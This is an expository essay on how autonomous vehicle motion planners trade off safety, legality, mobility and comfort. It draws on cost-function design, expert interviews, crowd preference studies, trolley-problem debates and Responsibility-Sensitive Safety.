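# Safety, legality, mobility and comfort as conflicting values in autonomous vehicle motion planning

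## How a self-driving car chooses a path, and where values enter

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver aboard, already carry the public. One operator, Waymo, has passed 200 million driverless miles, Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

The motion planner is the software that chooses where the car goes next. Many times a second it selects a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point along it. People want the trajectory to hurt nobody (safety), obey traffic law (legality), get passengers to their destination in reasonable time without holding up others (mobility), and give passengers a smooth ride (comfort). These are design values, things people consider important that a design is meant to serve. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for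 Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models trained for "safe, comfortable, and compliant" driving, which covers all of these values except mobility, an obvious goal for a taxi company.

Usually, one trajectory serves safety, legality, mobility and comfort well enough, but sometimes none does. For example, a delivery van may block the lane so that the only way around it crosses a solid line, or a cyclist may ride at half the speed of traffic on a road where passing is illegal.

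### From sensors to a chosen trajectory

A planner works from a description of the street that other software builds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the sources: cameras, which read signs and traffic lights; lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light; radar, which tracks speed and works in rain and fog; and a detailed stored map. The planner also needs a route and a forecast of where everyone else is about to go. All of this information is imperfect. Sensors have limited range, objects block the view, and the street has changed by the time the computer has processed a reading, as Roff pointed out in *The folly of trolleys* (2018).

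The car's planner next produces candidate trajectories. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a research planner from Karlsruhe that joins two existing planners. One follows handwritten rules. It picks the lane centre lines to follow, then combines five target speeds (from 20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three positions in the lane (centred, or a metre to either side). It simulates and scores the resulting 15 candidates and submits the best. The other planner is a neural network that learned from driving data, and it submits a trajectory of its own.

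Values enter before the planner scores the two options. None of the five target speeds is above the speed limit, so even without an explicit rule to obey the limit, the rule-based planner will not aim to exceed it, however the later stages weigh lateness.

Mosaic then checks both planners' trajectories and rejects any that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both fail, the car makes an emergency stop. On nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that tests planners in simulated traffic, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions and the combination caused 16. The check involves a judgement about responsibility, since it does not reject a trajectory for a crash that would be someone else's fault.

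Finally, the planner scores the remaining trajectories and picks the best. *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning with uncertain predictions, describes a scheme in which the car executes only the first control input of that trajectory, then repeats the entire calculation with new observations.

Some of Waymo's competitors rely increasingly on "end-to-end" systems, single neural networks that go from sensor data to driving. According to *MeanFuser* (2026), which presents one such system, these planners often also generate a set of candidate trajectories and select from it, using either a handwritten rule or a learned score, though *MeanFuser* itself drops the explicit scoring. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi developer Motional, uses a search to find safe candidates and a learned score to pick the most human-like one. The priorities in such a score come from the people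 whose driving supplied the data, so they are harder to identify than priorities written as a list of numbers. Waymo also uses learned models, but adds a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

### Costs, weights and constraints

A cost function is a formula that scores a trajectory by adding up what is bad about it. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple one for following a line on the road:

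J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the line) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The planner searches for the trajectory with the smallest J. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each term counts relative to the other. Raising C₂ makes the car steer more gently but follow the line less closely, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Engineers use the term mostly when they train a driving policy by trial and error. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), which describes the planner in Aurora's self-driving trucks, treats the two as interchangeable. Aurora learns much of its reward function from expert human drivers, by searching for the function under which their recorded choices are the most probable.

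Mosaic's score is a weighted average of three sub-scores between 0 and 1: time to collision (weight 7), progress along the route (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose the car approaches a slow cyclist from behind on a road wide enough to pass without entering the oncoming lane. Both candidates below have cleared the collision check, and their sub-scores are invented for illustration.

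| | Weight | A: stay behind | B: pass now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Trajectory A scores (7 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.0) / 14 = 0.79, and B scores (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.6) / 14 = 0.74. The car stays behind. Now lower the first weight from 7 to 5, which is what the nuPlan benchmark uses according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes it. A falls to 0.75 and B rises to 0.77, so the car passes. The tipping point is a weight of 5.5. The cyclist, the road and the sensor readings are the same in both cases. (nuPlan also gives speed-limit compliance a weight of 4, as *CaRL* (2025) notes, but if both candidates keep to the limit that term leaves their order alone.)

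With weights, a large enough gain in one good can always outweigh a loss in another, which is the wrong structure for some purposes. A designer could penalize a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such lopsided penalties can make the mathematics unstable and produce sudden, extreme control inputs. They prefer to make collision avoidance a hard constraint, a limit that no chosen trajectory may break, however abrupt the steering. But the more hard constraints a design contains, the more likely it is that some situation leaves no trajectory that satisfies them all. The usual solution is a soft constraint, which the car may break, but only with a stated and usually high penalty.

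Their simulations show the difference on a two-lane road with an obstacle in the car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. If the boundaries are soft, the car goes around the obstacle, over the dividing line or along the shoulder, depending on which carries the lower penalty. A constraint against hitting other vehicles still prevents it from pulling into oncoming traffic. Another approach, the rulebook, ranks driving rules by priority instead of assigning penalties for breaking them.

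### Values, requirements and measurements

Safety is a value, "do not hit pedestrians" is a design requirement that engineers can build towards and test, and time to collision is a quantity that a computer can calculate from positions and speeds. Discussions of a planner can conflate the three. Each step from value to requirement to quantity makes the idea easier to program but leaves something out.

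Gerdes and Thornton explicitly replace harm with collision, because a rule against harming people would require the car to estimate injuries, which it cannot do with any confidence. They give the highest priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, then with other vehicles, then with objects, so the car only has to sort what it detects into these categories. They accept that this ranking ignores severity. A car designed this way will accept heavy damage to property to spare a pedestrian a bruise, and they admit that this may not be the best outcome for society as a whole. They also note that a car could avoid its own collision in a way that makes one unavoidable for others. A car could also come so close that a pedestrian jumps back, badly frightened, without breaching the requirement.

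More is lost at the second step. Mosaic caps time to collision at three seconds, so a gap of 3 seconds and a gap of 30 get the same perfect score. A child standing at the kerb, about to run, doesn't lower the score, because the child is not yet on a collision course with anything. Neither does a cyclist travelling parallel to the car, even if the car passes within a hand's breadth. These omissions don't make it a bad measure. Le Large and colleagues gave it their highest weight because it was the most immediate safety signal they had at the moment of scoring. But someone still has to check separately whether a planner that maximises time to collision makes people safer.

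### What counts as a value conflict

A value conflict occurs when no available trajectory fully serves every design value. Two other kinds of problem look much like it to a bystander.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) uses the standard model of decisions under risk to separate uncertainty about facts from judgments about how good or bad outcomes are. The car assigns each possible state of the world a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and each outcome a utility, which is how good or bad that outcome is. It picks the action with the highest sum of credence × utility across the possible states.

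Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk and cannot tell whether anyone is about to step out. Slowing down prevents any harm but carries a penalty of 1 for the delay. Keeping speed carries no penalty if the crosswalk stays clear and a penalty of 500 if someone steps out. If the probability that someone will step out is 1%, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 5, so the car should slow down. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the car should keep its speed. Uncertainty and value conflict often occur together, but more information resolves only the uncertainty. Better sensors can improve the probability estimate, but they cannot determine the penalty of 500, which represents how bad it is to hit a person compared with making people wait.

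Technical failure can also look like a conflict between values. A car that brakes hard for a shadow serves none of the four values, and better engineering would remove the problem with no trade-off. From outside, the two can be hard to tell apart. The rule-based planner inside Mosaic only generates paths within a metre of the centre of its lane, so if a van blocks that lane, the list of 15 may contain no way past. An onlooker might think the car was putting the law before its passengers' time, when the list simply didn't include a path around the van. "Available" in the definition therefore has to mean what the car could physically do, whatever its software proposed.

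### Everyday driving and the trolley problem

Public discussion of self-driving cars has mostly started from the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the self-driving version, a car cannot avoid a crash, and the question is whom it should hit. A number of philosophers and engineers now think this is the wrong place to start.

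Part of their case is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Keeling, who rejects the conclusion, reports one version of the argument: a dilemma requires an unavoidable collision and a car that can still choose its victim, but a car moving too fast to stop probably cannot steer precisely enough to choose. That is plausible, but rarity alone is a weak reason to ignore an event when the fleet is large. Waymo writes of handling one-in-a-million events every week.

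The objection about information seems to me stronger than the one about rarity, if only because scale does nothing to weaken it.

Dilemmas in the literature depend on details such as whether a pedestrian is drunk, old or a criminal. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, finds that a car could learn most of these details only by constantly collecting personal data about everyone nearby, which would greatly reduce their privacy. Even counting people is difficult, because those in front hide those behind. Roff adds that the car makes a sequence of choices, each based on probabilities, rather than a single choice with known results.

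Small trade-offs also matter more when they are repeated across a fleet. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues observe in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) that human drivers settle these trade-offs by feel, one at a time, whereas an automated vehicle has to encode them across every car that runs the software. Suppose approaching hidden crosswalks slightly faster adds a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of hitting someone each time. On average, a driver who passes a thousand of them a year would hit one extra person every 100,000 years, while a fleet that passes a billion a year would hit ten extra people every year.

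Some ordinary driving involves no such conflict. Suryana and colleagues set aside cases such as braking for a car that cuts in, where everyone benefits from the same response. At a hidden crosswalk, interests diverge because slowing down protects the pedestrian but delays traffic.

Davnall also uses physics to answer the dilemmas themselves. A tyre has limited grip, which braking and steering share. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less hard, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or exceed its grip and skid. In the research Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and take the impact on its side. In a 30 mph impact, the driver's risk of death is about 3% if the front is struck and 25% if the side is struck. Davnall concludes that the car should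 brake as hard as it can in a straight line, because it cannot know enough about what lies to either side to justify the dangers of swerving.

Davnall explicitly limits the argument to one vehicle and obstacles that are not vehicles on the road. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues instead from moral and legal responsibility and reaches a similar rule, that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without putting others at risk.

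Keeling replies that these objections mistake the purpose of trolley cases. A simplified dilemma can test which considerations a design ought to give weight to, even if no car ever meets it, just as the ideal gas law describes real gases well enough to be useful although no gas is ideal. To test the claim that a car should simply minimise harm, Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. If harm were all that mattered, the car would be obliged to do this. Most people would presumably say that it may brake instead, so something besides the amount of harm must count, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die. Such findings can inform value sensitive design, a method for turning stakeholders' values into technical requirements.

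This reply rebuts the claim that the dilemmas are worthless, though Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes their usefulness as still controversial among philosophers. But Keeling concedes that cars cannot use answers to trolley cases as crash instructions. The cases also set one harm against another, which is narrower than what everyday driving requires. "Hit the brakes" is not enough guidance for everyday driving either. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone intended them to. A car that moves half a metre away from a truck on its left moves half a metre closer to the cyclist on its right. This is not an emergency, and braking would not settle how much room each should get, but the planner still has to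 put the car somewhere in the lane.

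## What people want from the way a car drives

How much room a car should leave the cyclist on its right, when that means leaving less for the truck on its left, depends partly on whom you ask. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list the stakeholders, or those whose interests the car's driving affects, as passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. They expect the weight given to each group's interests to differ between manufacturers, and even for the same car between regions with different driving cultures. They looked for research on how to measure whether a scoring formula fits its stakeholders' interests, and found none.

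Without such a measure, researchers usually ask people instead. They have interviewed experts, surveyed the public and paid crowd workers to compare videos of driving.

### Who has a stake, and in what

The most detailed account of these interests comes from Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles. According to the experts, passengers want to arrive on time, without harsh braking or needless yielding. Cyclists want room and dislike having a car stay close behind them. Pedestrians want to know what the car is about to do, and may take its slowing down as an invitation to cross. Other drivers want it to merge smoothly and not hold them up. Local communities have their own customs about who goes first, and the wider public cares about emissions. Operators and manufacturers need all of these people to accept the car. In the interview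 materials, road policymakers also want cars and bicycles to keep to their marked lanes.

These are mostly experts' beliefs about what other people want, and some would be easy to check by asking those people. The same person can hold several of these interests in one day, as a passenger in the morning and a cyclist in the evening, so survey answers may depend on which role the question brings to mind.

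### Eighteen experts and thirteen kinds of reason

Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts from seven countries, starting with their own professional contacts and then following referrals. Eighteen agreed to take part, 12 from academia and 6 from industry. Their specialties were motion planning, ethics, safety and human behaviour, with one expert in law. According to the paper, the participants also came from seven countries, but its list of them includes only four: the Netherlands (seven people), the United States (six), the UK (four) and Israel (one).

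Each expert completed an online questionnaire during a video call, while a researcher watched and mostly kept quiet. The experts first answered broad questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how those might affect the plan. They then watched a clip of a car catching up with a cyclist, predicted what everyone would do next, gave reasons, and described how the intentions of those involved could conflict. Later they ranked the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker, and also ranked three actions the car could take. Suryana and colleagues have left those rankings for future work, which is unfortunate, because a ranking is close to what a planner needs.

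The researchers sorted the answers to the broad questions into thirteen categories of reasons.

| Category | An example from the experts |
|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Behave like a "good driver" whom others can see obeying the law |
| Social legitimacy | Stop at a red light even when there is no hazard |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to cut emissions |
| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians the same consideration as people in cars |
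| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Respect a passenger's wish to get home sooner |
| User and public acceptance | Drive so that passengers feel safe enough not to intervene |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Follow local customs about yielding |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | Leave extra room where something blocks the view |
| Human interaction management | Slow down to show a pedestrian that the car is yielding |
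| Comfort and user experience | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous vehicle control | Keep monitoring the road on quiet stretches too |
| Control transition | Give a human driver clear warning before handing over |
| Driver and system vigilance | Don't count on a human supervisor to stay alert |

Four of these are safety, legality, mobility and comfort under other names. Fairness, pollution, local custom and whether people can tell what the car is about to do either fall outside those four categories or fit them only loosely.

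Suryana and colleagues also placed the reasons at four levels. Moral or normative reasons are principles and social rules, such as fairness. Strategic reasons concern the whole trip, such as how long it takes. Tactical reasons concern manoeuvres around other people, such as merging, and operational reasons concern moment-to-moment control, such as braking. One category can appear at several levels. Some experts saw obeying the law as a moral baseline, while one saw it as a tactical matter of looking predictable to others on the road, and another as an operational matter of logging red-light violations. Control transition and driver vigilance came up only at the operational level, and they mostly don't apply to a robotaxi because it has no driver.

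### The cyclist and the double yellow line

In the filmed case, a passenger is 20 minutes from an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane. That lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

The passenger loses one minute for every two spent behind the cyclist. The description omits how long the cyclist will stay on this road, so one expert could have imagined a delay of a few seconds while another imagined one long enough to miss a meeting.

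Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to pass gave more reasons, including the passenger's hurry, discomfort at travelling so slowly, and frustration among the drivers behind. One pointed out that British rules allow drivers to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph. Five experts described a human taking over from the car to pass. That is a realistic prediction for a car with a licensed driver at the wheel, but it resolves the conflict by having a person break the rule instead of the car, and a robotaxi passenger can't take over.

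Several experts said what the car should do, although the questions did not cover this. One, the only expert in the group who specialised in the law of automated vehicles, thought it should stay behind because developers should keep programming cars to follow traffic rules. At least six others thought the car should pass. They argued that holding up traffic creates risk and adds emissions, that waiting makes passengers uncomfortable, that a car following too closely puts stress on the cyclist, and that the public won't accept cars that drive this way.

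The six-to-one count is not decisive, because it includes only remarks that people happened to volunteer, in a group with one lawyer. The paper also describes one of the six, a human-factors researcher, as favouring strict rule-following on principle, which is hard to reconcile with crossing the line.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and legal compliance as conditional. They propose three guidelines. The car should always put safety first. It should act pragmatically where strict obedience to the law would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, provided safety is fully maintained. It should obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions.

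Whether the car should pass depends mostly on the condition about safety, and the experts disagreed about what that condition requires. A researcher in planning algorithms thought that staying behind was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre. An American safety consultant thought that passing was safer because it avoided disrupting traffic. People who agree on "safety first" could therefore still disagree about what the car should do. The double yellow line is also evidence about safety, since the description says that it is there for safety reasons. Even when the sensors show an empty lane, a planner has to account for the possibility that whoever had the line painted may have known something about the road that the sensors can't detect.

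### Surveys of experts and of the public

For *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) asked a larger group of experts to rate what cars need in order to behave predictably and meet the expectations of others on the road. They received 99 responses to their online survey and analysed 90, from 29 countries. Most respondents came from Europe and China, and only one from the United States. Of the 90, 54 worked directly on automated vehicles. By profession, 49 were researchers, 18 consultants and 7 policymakers.

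The respondents rated nine technical capabilities from 1 (least needed) to 7 (strongly needed). Anticipating what other road users will do came first, with an average of 6.29. Balancing multiple goals averaged 5.76, and managing trade-offs between the car's benefits and everyone else's averaged 5.61. All nine averaged above 4.8, so the survey shows more about what experts want to add than about what they would give up to get it. Even experts who gave trade-off management the same high rating could disagree about which trade-offs the car should make.

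They also judged balancing multiple goals to be the easiest of six capabilities to model mathematically, and adapting to social and cultural norms the hardest. The first judgment is fair as far as the arithmetic goes, but arithmetic doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get.

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 people in Britain as citizens, asking how they wanted the roads to work. Most surveys of the public have treated people as potential customers. In late 2021, 58% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle and 24% said they would be comfortable. For sharing the road with one, the figures were 55% and 26%. Across five surveys since 2015, comfort rose slightly between 2016 and 2018/19 and had fallen again by 2021.

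These figures measure feelings about self-driving vehicles in general, so an engineer can't use them to decide how closely a car should follow a bicycle. They also predate nearly all of Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, and people who have shared a street with robotaxis for a year may answer differently. Still, questions about sharing the road capture the views of people who will never buy a ride. The London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear were also interested in other drivers. They surveyed about 12,000 people in 11 European countries and held focus groups with 48 more, treating the road as a "social space" with unwritten rules.

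### Comparing one drive with another

Asking people to compare two ways of driving the same stretch of road gets closer to the decision a planner makes. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) at Motional, the robotaxi developer, did this with 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. They hired 65 people with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants watched pairs of videos and picked the one that showed more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

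Helou and colleagues measured agreement on each pair of videos as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total. If 10 of 14 people choose one video, agreement is (10 − 4) / 14 = 0.43. The measure runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Agreement was above 0.8 on 763 pairs (45%), meaning that more than 90% of annotators chose the same video. It was 0.4 or lower on 326 pairs (19%), where the majority was at most 70%. The researchers chose scenarios to bring out trade-offs between driving rules, so this much agreement is fairly impressive.

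They then tested whether a model could predict the crowd's choices from how badly each drive broke 14 rules, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of pedestrians. The most accurate model, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), matched the crowd's overall ranking 82.3% of the time. A rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data, with a small decision tree for the pairs it left unranked, matched it 78.4% of the time. The median annotator matched it 84.1% of the time. A short list of rules evidently captures much of what people mean by reasonable driving, at least on the simple streets in this simulation, which had sunny weather and no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Annotators also had trouble judging speed and comfort from a video.

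*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire, usable with any AI system, that measures how far people feel the system's behaviour matches their values, goals and preferences. The researchers collected 1,429 items from earlier work, cut them to 274, and had seven experts pick the 106 most relevant. They recruited 673 people in the US and UK, of whom 601 completed the study. Each person rated all 106 items for one of six scenarios, which included a self-driving car, a household robot and a travel-planning chatbot. The researchers removed careless responses and analysed the remaining 518.

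Further testing left 13 items in two groups. Eight concern whether the system seems to understand the person, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern whether its actions fit what the person wanted.

To check the scale, Hegemann and colleagues showed people one of two videos filmed from inside a self-driving car as it turned left across oncoming traffic. In one the car made a risky turn, and in the other it waited for the oncoming traffic to stop. The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on fitting what the viewer wanted, a large effect, but only 0.24 higher on understanding the viewer. With a six-item version of the scale, the difference in understanding was not statistically significant. Viewers apparently found the careful driving closer to what they wanted without thinking that the car understood them much better. They also saw the turn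 only from a passenger's position, and an oncoming driver who had to stop for the careful car might have rated it lower.

### Agreement on safety, and disagreement about the rest

People in all of these groups favour safety when the danger is obvious. In one of Motional's comparisons, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and another vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 annotators thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The simulator did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, which may explain some of the other five responses. But nobody wants safety to override everything else. One of the Delft experts said that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move.

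People's views on breaking traffic law depend on which rule the car breaks and how badly. All 14 annotators who saw one pair preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed another vehicle much too closely. The experts' rulebook ranked the two cars the other way around, because it placed keeping to the correct side above keeping clear of vehicles and counted even a small breach of the higher rule as worse than a large breach of the lower one.

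Individual Delft experts also combined strict and flexible views of traffic law. The American safety consultant wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous, but also wanted them to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it. A Dutch ethicist wanted them to stop at a red light even with no hazard around, but thought human drivers would find it "stupid" to stay behind the cyclist when the opposite lane was empty. In a 2014 Robohub reader poll, *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?*, 33% of participants said that an autonomous car should never exceed the speed limit in a city. The participants were readers of a robotics website who chose to take part, so the poll is only weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

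Views on time depend partly on who is waiting. Dong and colleagues interviewed ten experts before their survey and reported that most current cars drive too defensively, to the detriment of traffic. Motional's annotators sometimes agreed. In one pair, a car changed lanes to stay further from pedestrians who were off the road, and all 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane. However, the annotators were experienced drivers, and no one asked pedestrians for their view. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that did worse on the rule about keeping clear of pedestrians in the road but drove much more slowly. Drivers can evidently put caution ahead of time when the danger is obvious to them.

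The Delft experts usually discussed comfort in connection with something else, such as public acceptance or the risk that an anxious passenger will grab the controls. They also applied the word to people outside the car, including a cyclist whom a car is following closely. The cyclist's comfort is distinct from the physical smoothness of the ride, and a planner that scores only the passengers' comfort would miss it.

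### From "people prefer this" to "the car should do this"

People's preferences matter because passengers who dislike how a car drives may intervene at a dangerous moment or stop using it. Preferences can also expose mistakes in a reward function. Knox and colleagues propose a simple check for any reward function: if people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the function should score it higher. This gives public opinion a smaller role than letting it set the weights, because a mismatch is only a reason for the designer to look again, and sometimes people will be wrong.

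Fitting a planner to majority opinion is riskier. In Motional's pedestrian-or-vehicle example, two models trained on the annotators' choices, including the random forest, ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome, although 29 of the 34 annotators had chosen the opposite. A model can match people's judgements on average and still fail on the case that matters most. The hand-written rulebook ranked the two outcomes correctly because avoiding collisions with pedestrians was its top rule.

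Even copying the crowd's choices perfectly would leave a problem, because every vote counts equally, however much the voter has at stake. Suppose 90 drivers and 10 cyclists use a street, and everyone votes on how much room a car should leave when it overtakes a bicycle. If each votes for their own convenience, the close pass wins by 90 to 10, which saves the drivers a few seconds and puts the cyclists in danger. Helou and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat by asking annotators which drive was more reasonable instead of which one they would enjoy, but annotators who only drive may still judge what is reasonable from a driver's point of view.

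People can also want different things as citizens and as customers. Dong and colleagues describe an online study of crash algorithms by Joo and Kim (2023). Participants rated a car that would minimise total harm as more ethical and better for society than one that would protect its passengers first. But they trusted the passenger-first car more, preferred it for themselves and were more willing to pay extra for it. The conflict may be weaker in everyday driving, but a company that relies only on its customers' ratings will learn mostly what people want as customers.

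Observing what people do, instead of asking them what they want, has its own problems. The expert drivers who supply Aurora's data at least make real choices. But recordings contain few rare or dangerous situations, as Helou and colleagues point out, and they preserve bad habits along with good ones. Many drivers exceed the speed limit while accepting that it exists for good reason, and recordings of their speed capture only the habit. Hegemann and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that has learned that a professor always refuses thesis extensions. It refuses one to a student with a family emergency, though the professor would have granted it, because it follows the professor's past decisions without accounting for the values behind them. They also cite a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, in which 82% of the papers treated preferences as a stand-in for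 values.

The cyclist interviews contain a similar slip. Suryana and colleagues define reasons as considerations that justify an action, and set motives aside. But in their questions about the film, they asked what everyone would do and why, which invites answers about motives. For example, being late for a meeting explains why a driver crosses a double yellow line, but may not justify crossing it.

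Experts can correct some public mistakes, especially about facts. They probably know more than most people about how often drivers misjudge an overtaking gap or what a sensor can detect. It is much less clear why 18 people from the researchers' professional networks should decide for everyone else how many minutes of a passenger's time are worth a small risk to a cyclist, particularly if some of them work for the industry. When experts say that cyclists dislike a car following them, the next step is to ask cyclists.

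Some people's views are missing. Motional's requirement of 20,000 miles of driving excluded children, most teenagers and everyone who doesn't drive, many of whom encounter cars mainly as pedestrians. Hegemann and colleagues recruited only English speakers in two countries. Young children can't fill in a questionnaire about following distances, although a car that relies on pedestrians to behave sensibly puts them at particular risk. Adults can speak for them, as school districts have done in complaints about robotaxis and stopped school buses, but surveying more drivers won't supply the missing views. Whoever sets the weights has to account properly for children's safety without survey results to support the choice.

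## Safety and mobility: how cautious should a car be

Driving slowly past a school makes a car less likely to hurt someone but also delays the traffic behind it. This is a trade-off between safety and mobility, and people use both words in several senses.

Safety may mean having no collisions, keeping expected harm low, keeping a margin such as a gap long enough to stop in, or never being at fault. Expected harm counts both how likely each collision is and how badly it would hurt people. A car can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a robotaxi that another driver hits at a red light has had a collision without being at fault. A car that passes a cyclist closely at speed has kept no margin, even if it doesn't hit them.

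Mobility may mean a short journey for the passenger, a road that carries many vehicles per hour, or a car that doesn't block other people. It may also mean being able to get a ride at all. In October 2026 Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Elon Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. The limit doesn't make any trip slower, but someone who wants to go home at midnight has to find another way.

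### The argument from the parked car

Few people think that safety should be the only value in a car's design. The usual argument against it runs as follows.

1. A car that never moves cannot run into anyone.
2. If safety were the only value, the best car would therefore be one that never moves.
3. People build cars to get somewhere, so a car that never moves is useless to them.
4. A car that moves among other people always carries some risk of hurting them.
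5. Anyone who puts a car on the road therefore accepts some risk, and the question is how much.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while working at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by others on a highway has no such action, because it can't stop one of them from steering into it. Cars get surrounded on every highway with more than two lanes, so a rule against ever being surrounded would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

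The argument is sound within limits, but its opening premise, that a stationary car is safe, does not always hold. If a robotaxi stays in its garage, the person who would have ridden in it still wants to get home and may drive there tired. Whether parking the robotaxi makes the streets safer therefore depends on what replaces the trip. The premise also fails for a car that stops in a traffic lane, where other vehicles may hit it.

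Operators can also park their cars for only part of the day. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. A permanently parked car would be useless, but that is no reason to reject a request to park for a few hours a day.

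The last step doesn't specify who accepts the risk. A passenger takes on some risk in return for a ride, but a child on the pavement bears some risk and gets nothing directly from that trip. The argument shows that a society with cars tolerates some danger from them, but not whether a company may decide how much danger the child should face.

Supporters of Vision Zero, the road-safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997 and many cities have since copied, oppose the argument more directly. The policy aims for a road system that kills or seriously injures nobody, and its supporters deny that faster travel can ever justify a death. On this view, it is wrong to ask how much risk to accept, because doing so treats deaths as something that can be traded for faster travel. Waymo has also invoked the policy, presenting its reductions in severe crashes as steps on "the path to Vision Zero".

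Vision Zero aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, not minor collisions, so it allows a car to move as long as people would survive the mistakes that it and others are likely to make. Supporters usually propose a limit of about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, because the risk of death in Davnall's figures rises steeply above that speed.

Even at 30 km/h, though, some pedestrians die, so a supporter of Vision Zero who lets cars move at all has to accept some risk of death. But after a death, a designer committed to Vision Zero would have to change something, while one who had accepted a few deaths a year in exchange for reasonable journey times could leave the software alone because the death was within the forecast. That seems a good reason to keep Vision Zero as an aim. It is less helpful for the far more frequent choices in which nobody is likely to die, such as how long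 a car should wait behind a parked van.

### How much room to leave in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for how much risk a car should accept. Since no car can guarantee that nobody will hit it, they aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They present the model as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others.

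The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model starts from five rules. A car should not hit someone from behind or cut in recklessly. It should treat right of way as something others give rather than something it can take, and it should be careful where visibility is limited. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it should do so. Without the last rule, a car could satisfy the model without trying to avoid crashes that were someone else's fault.

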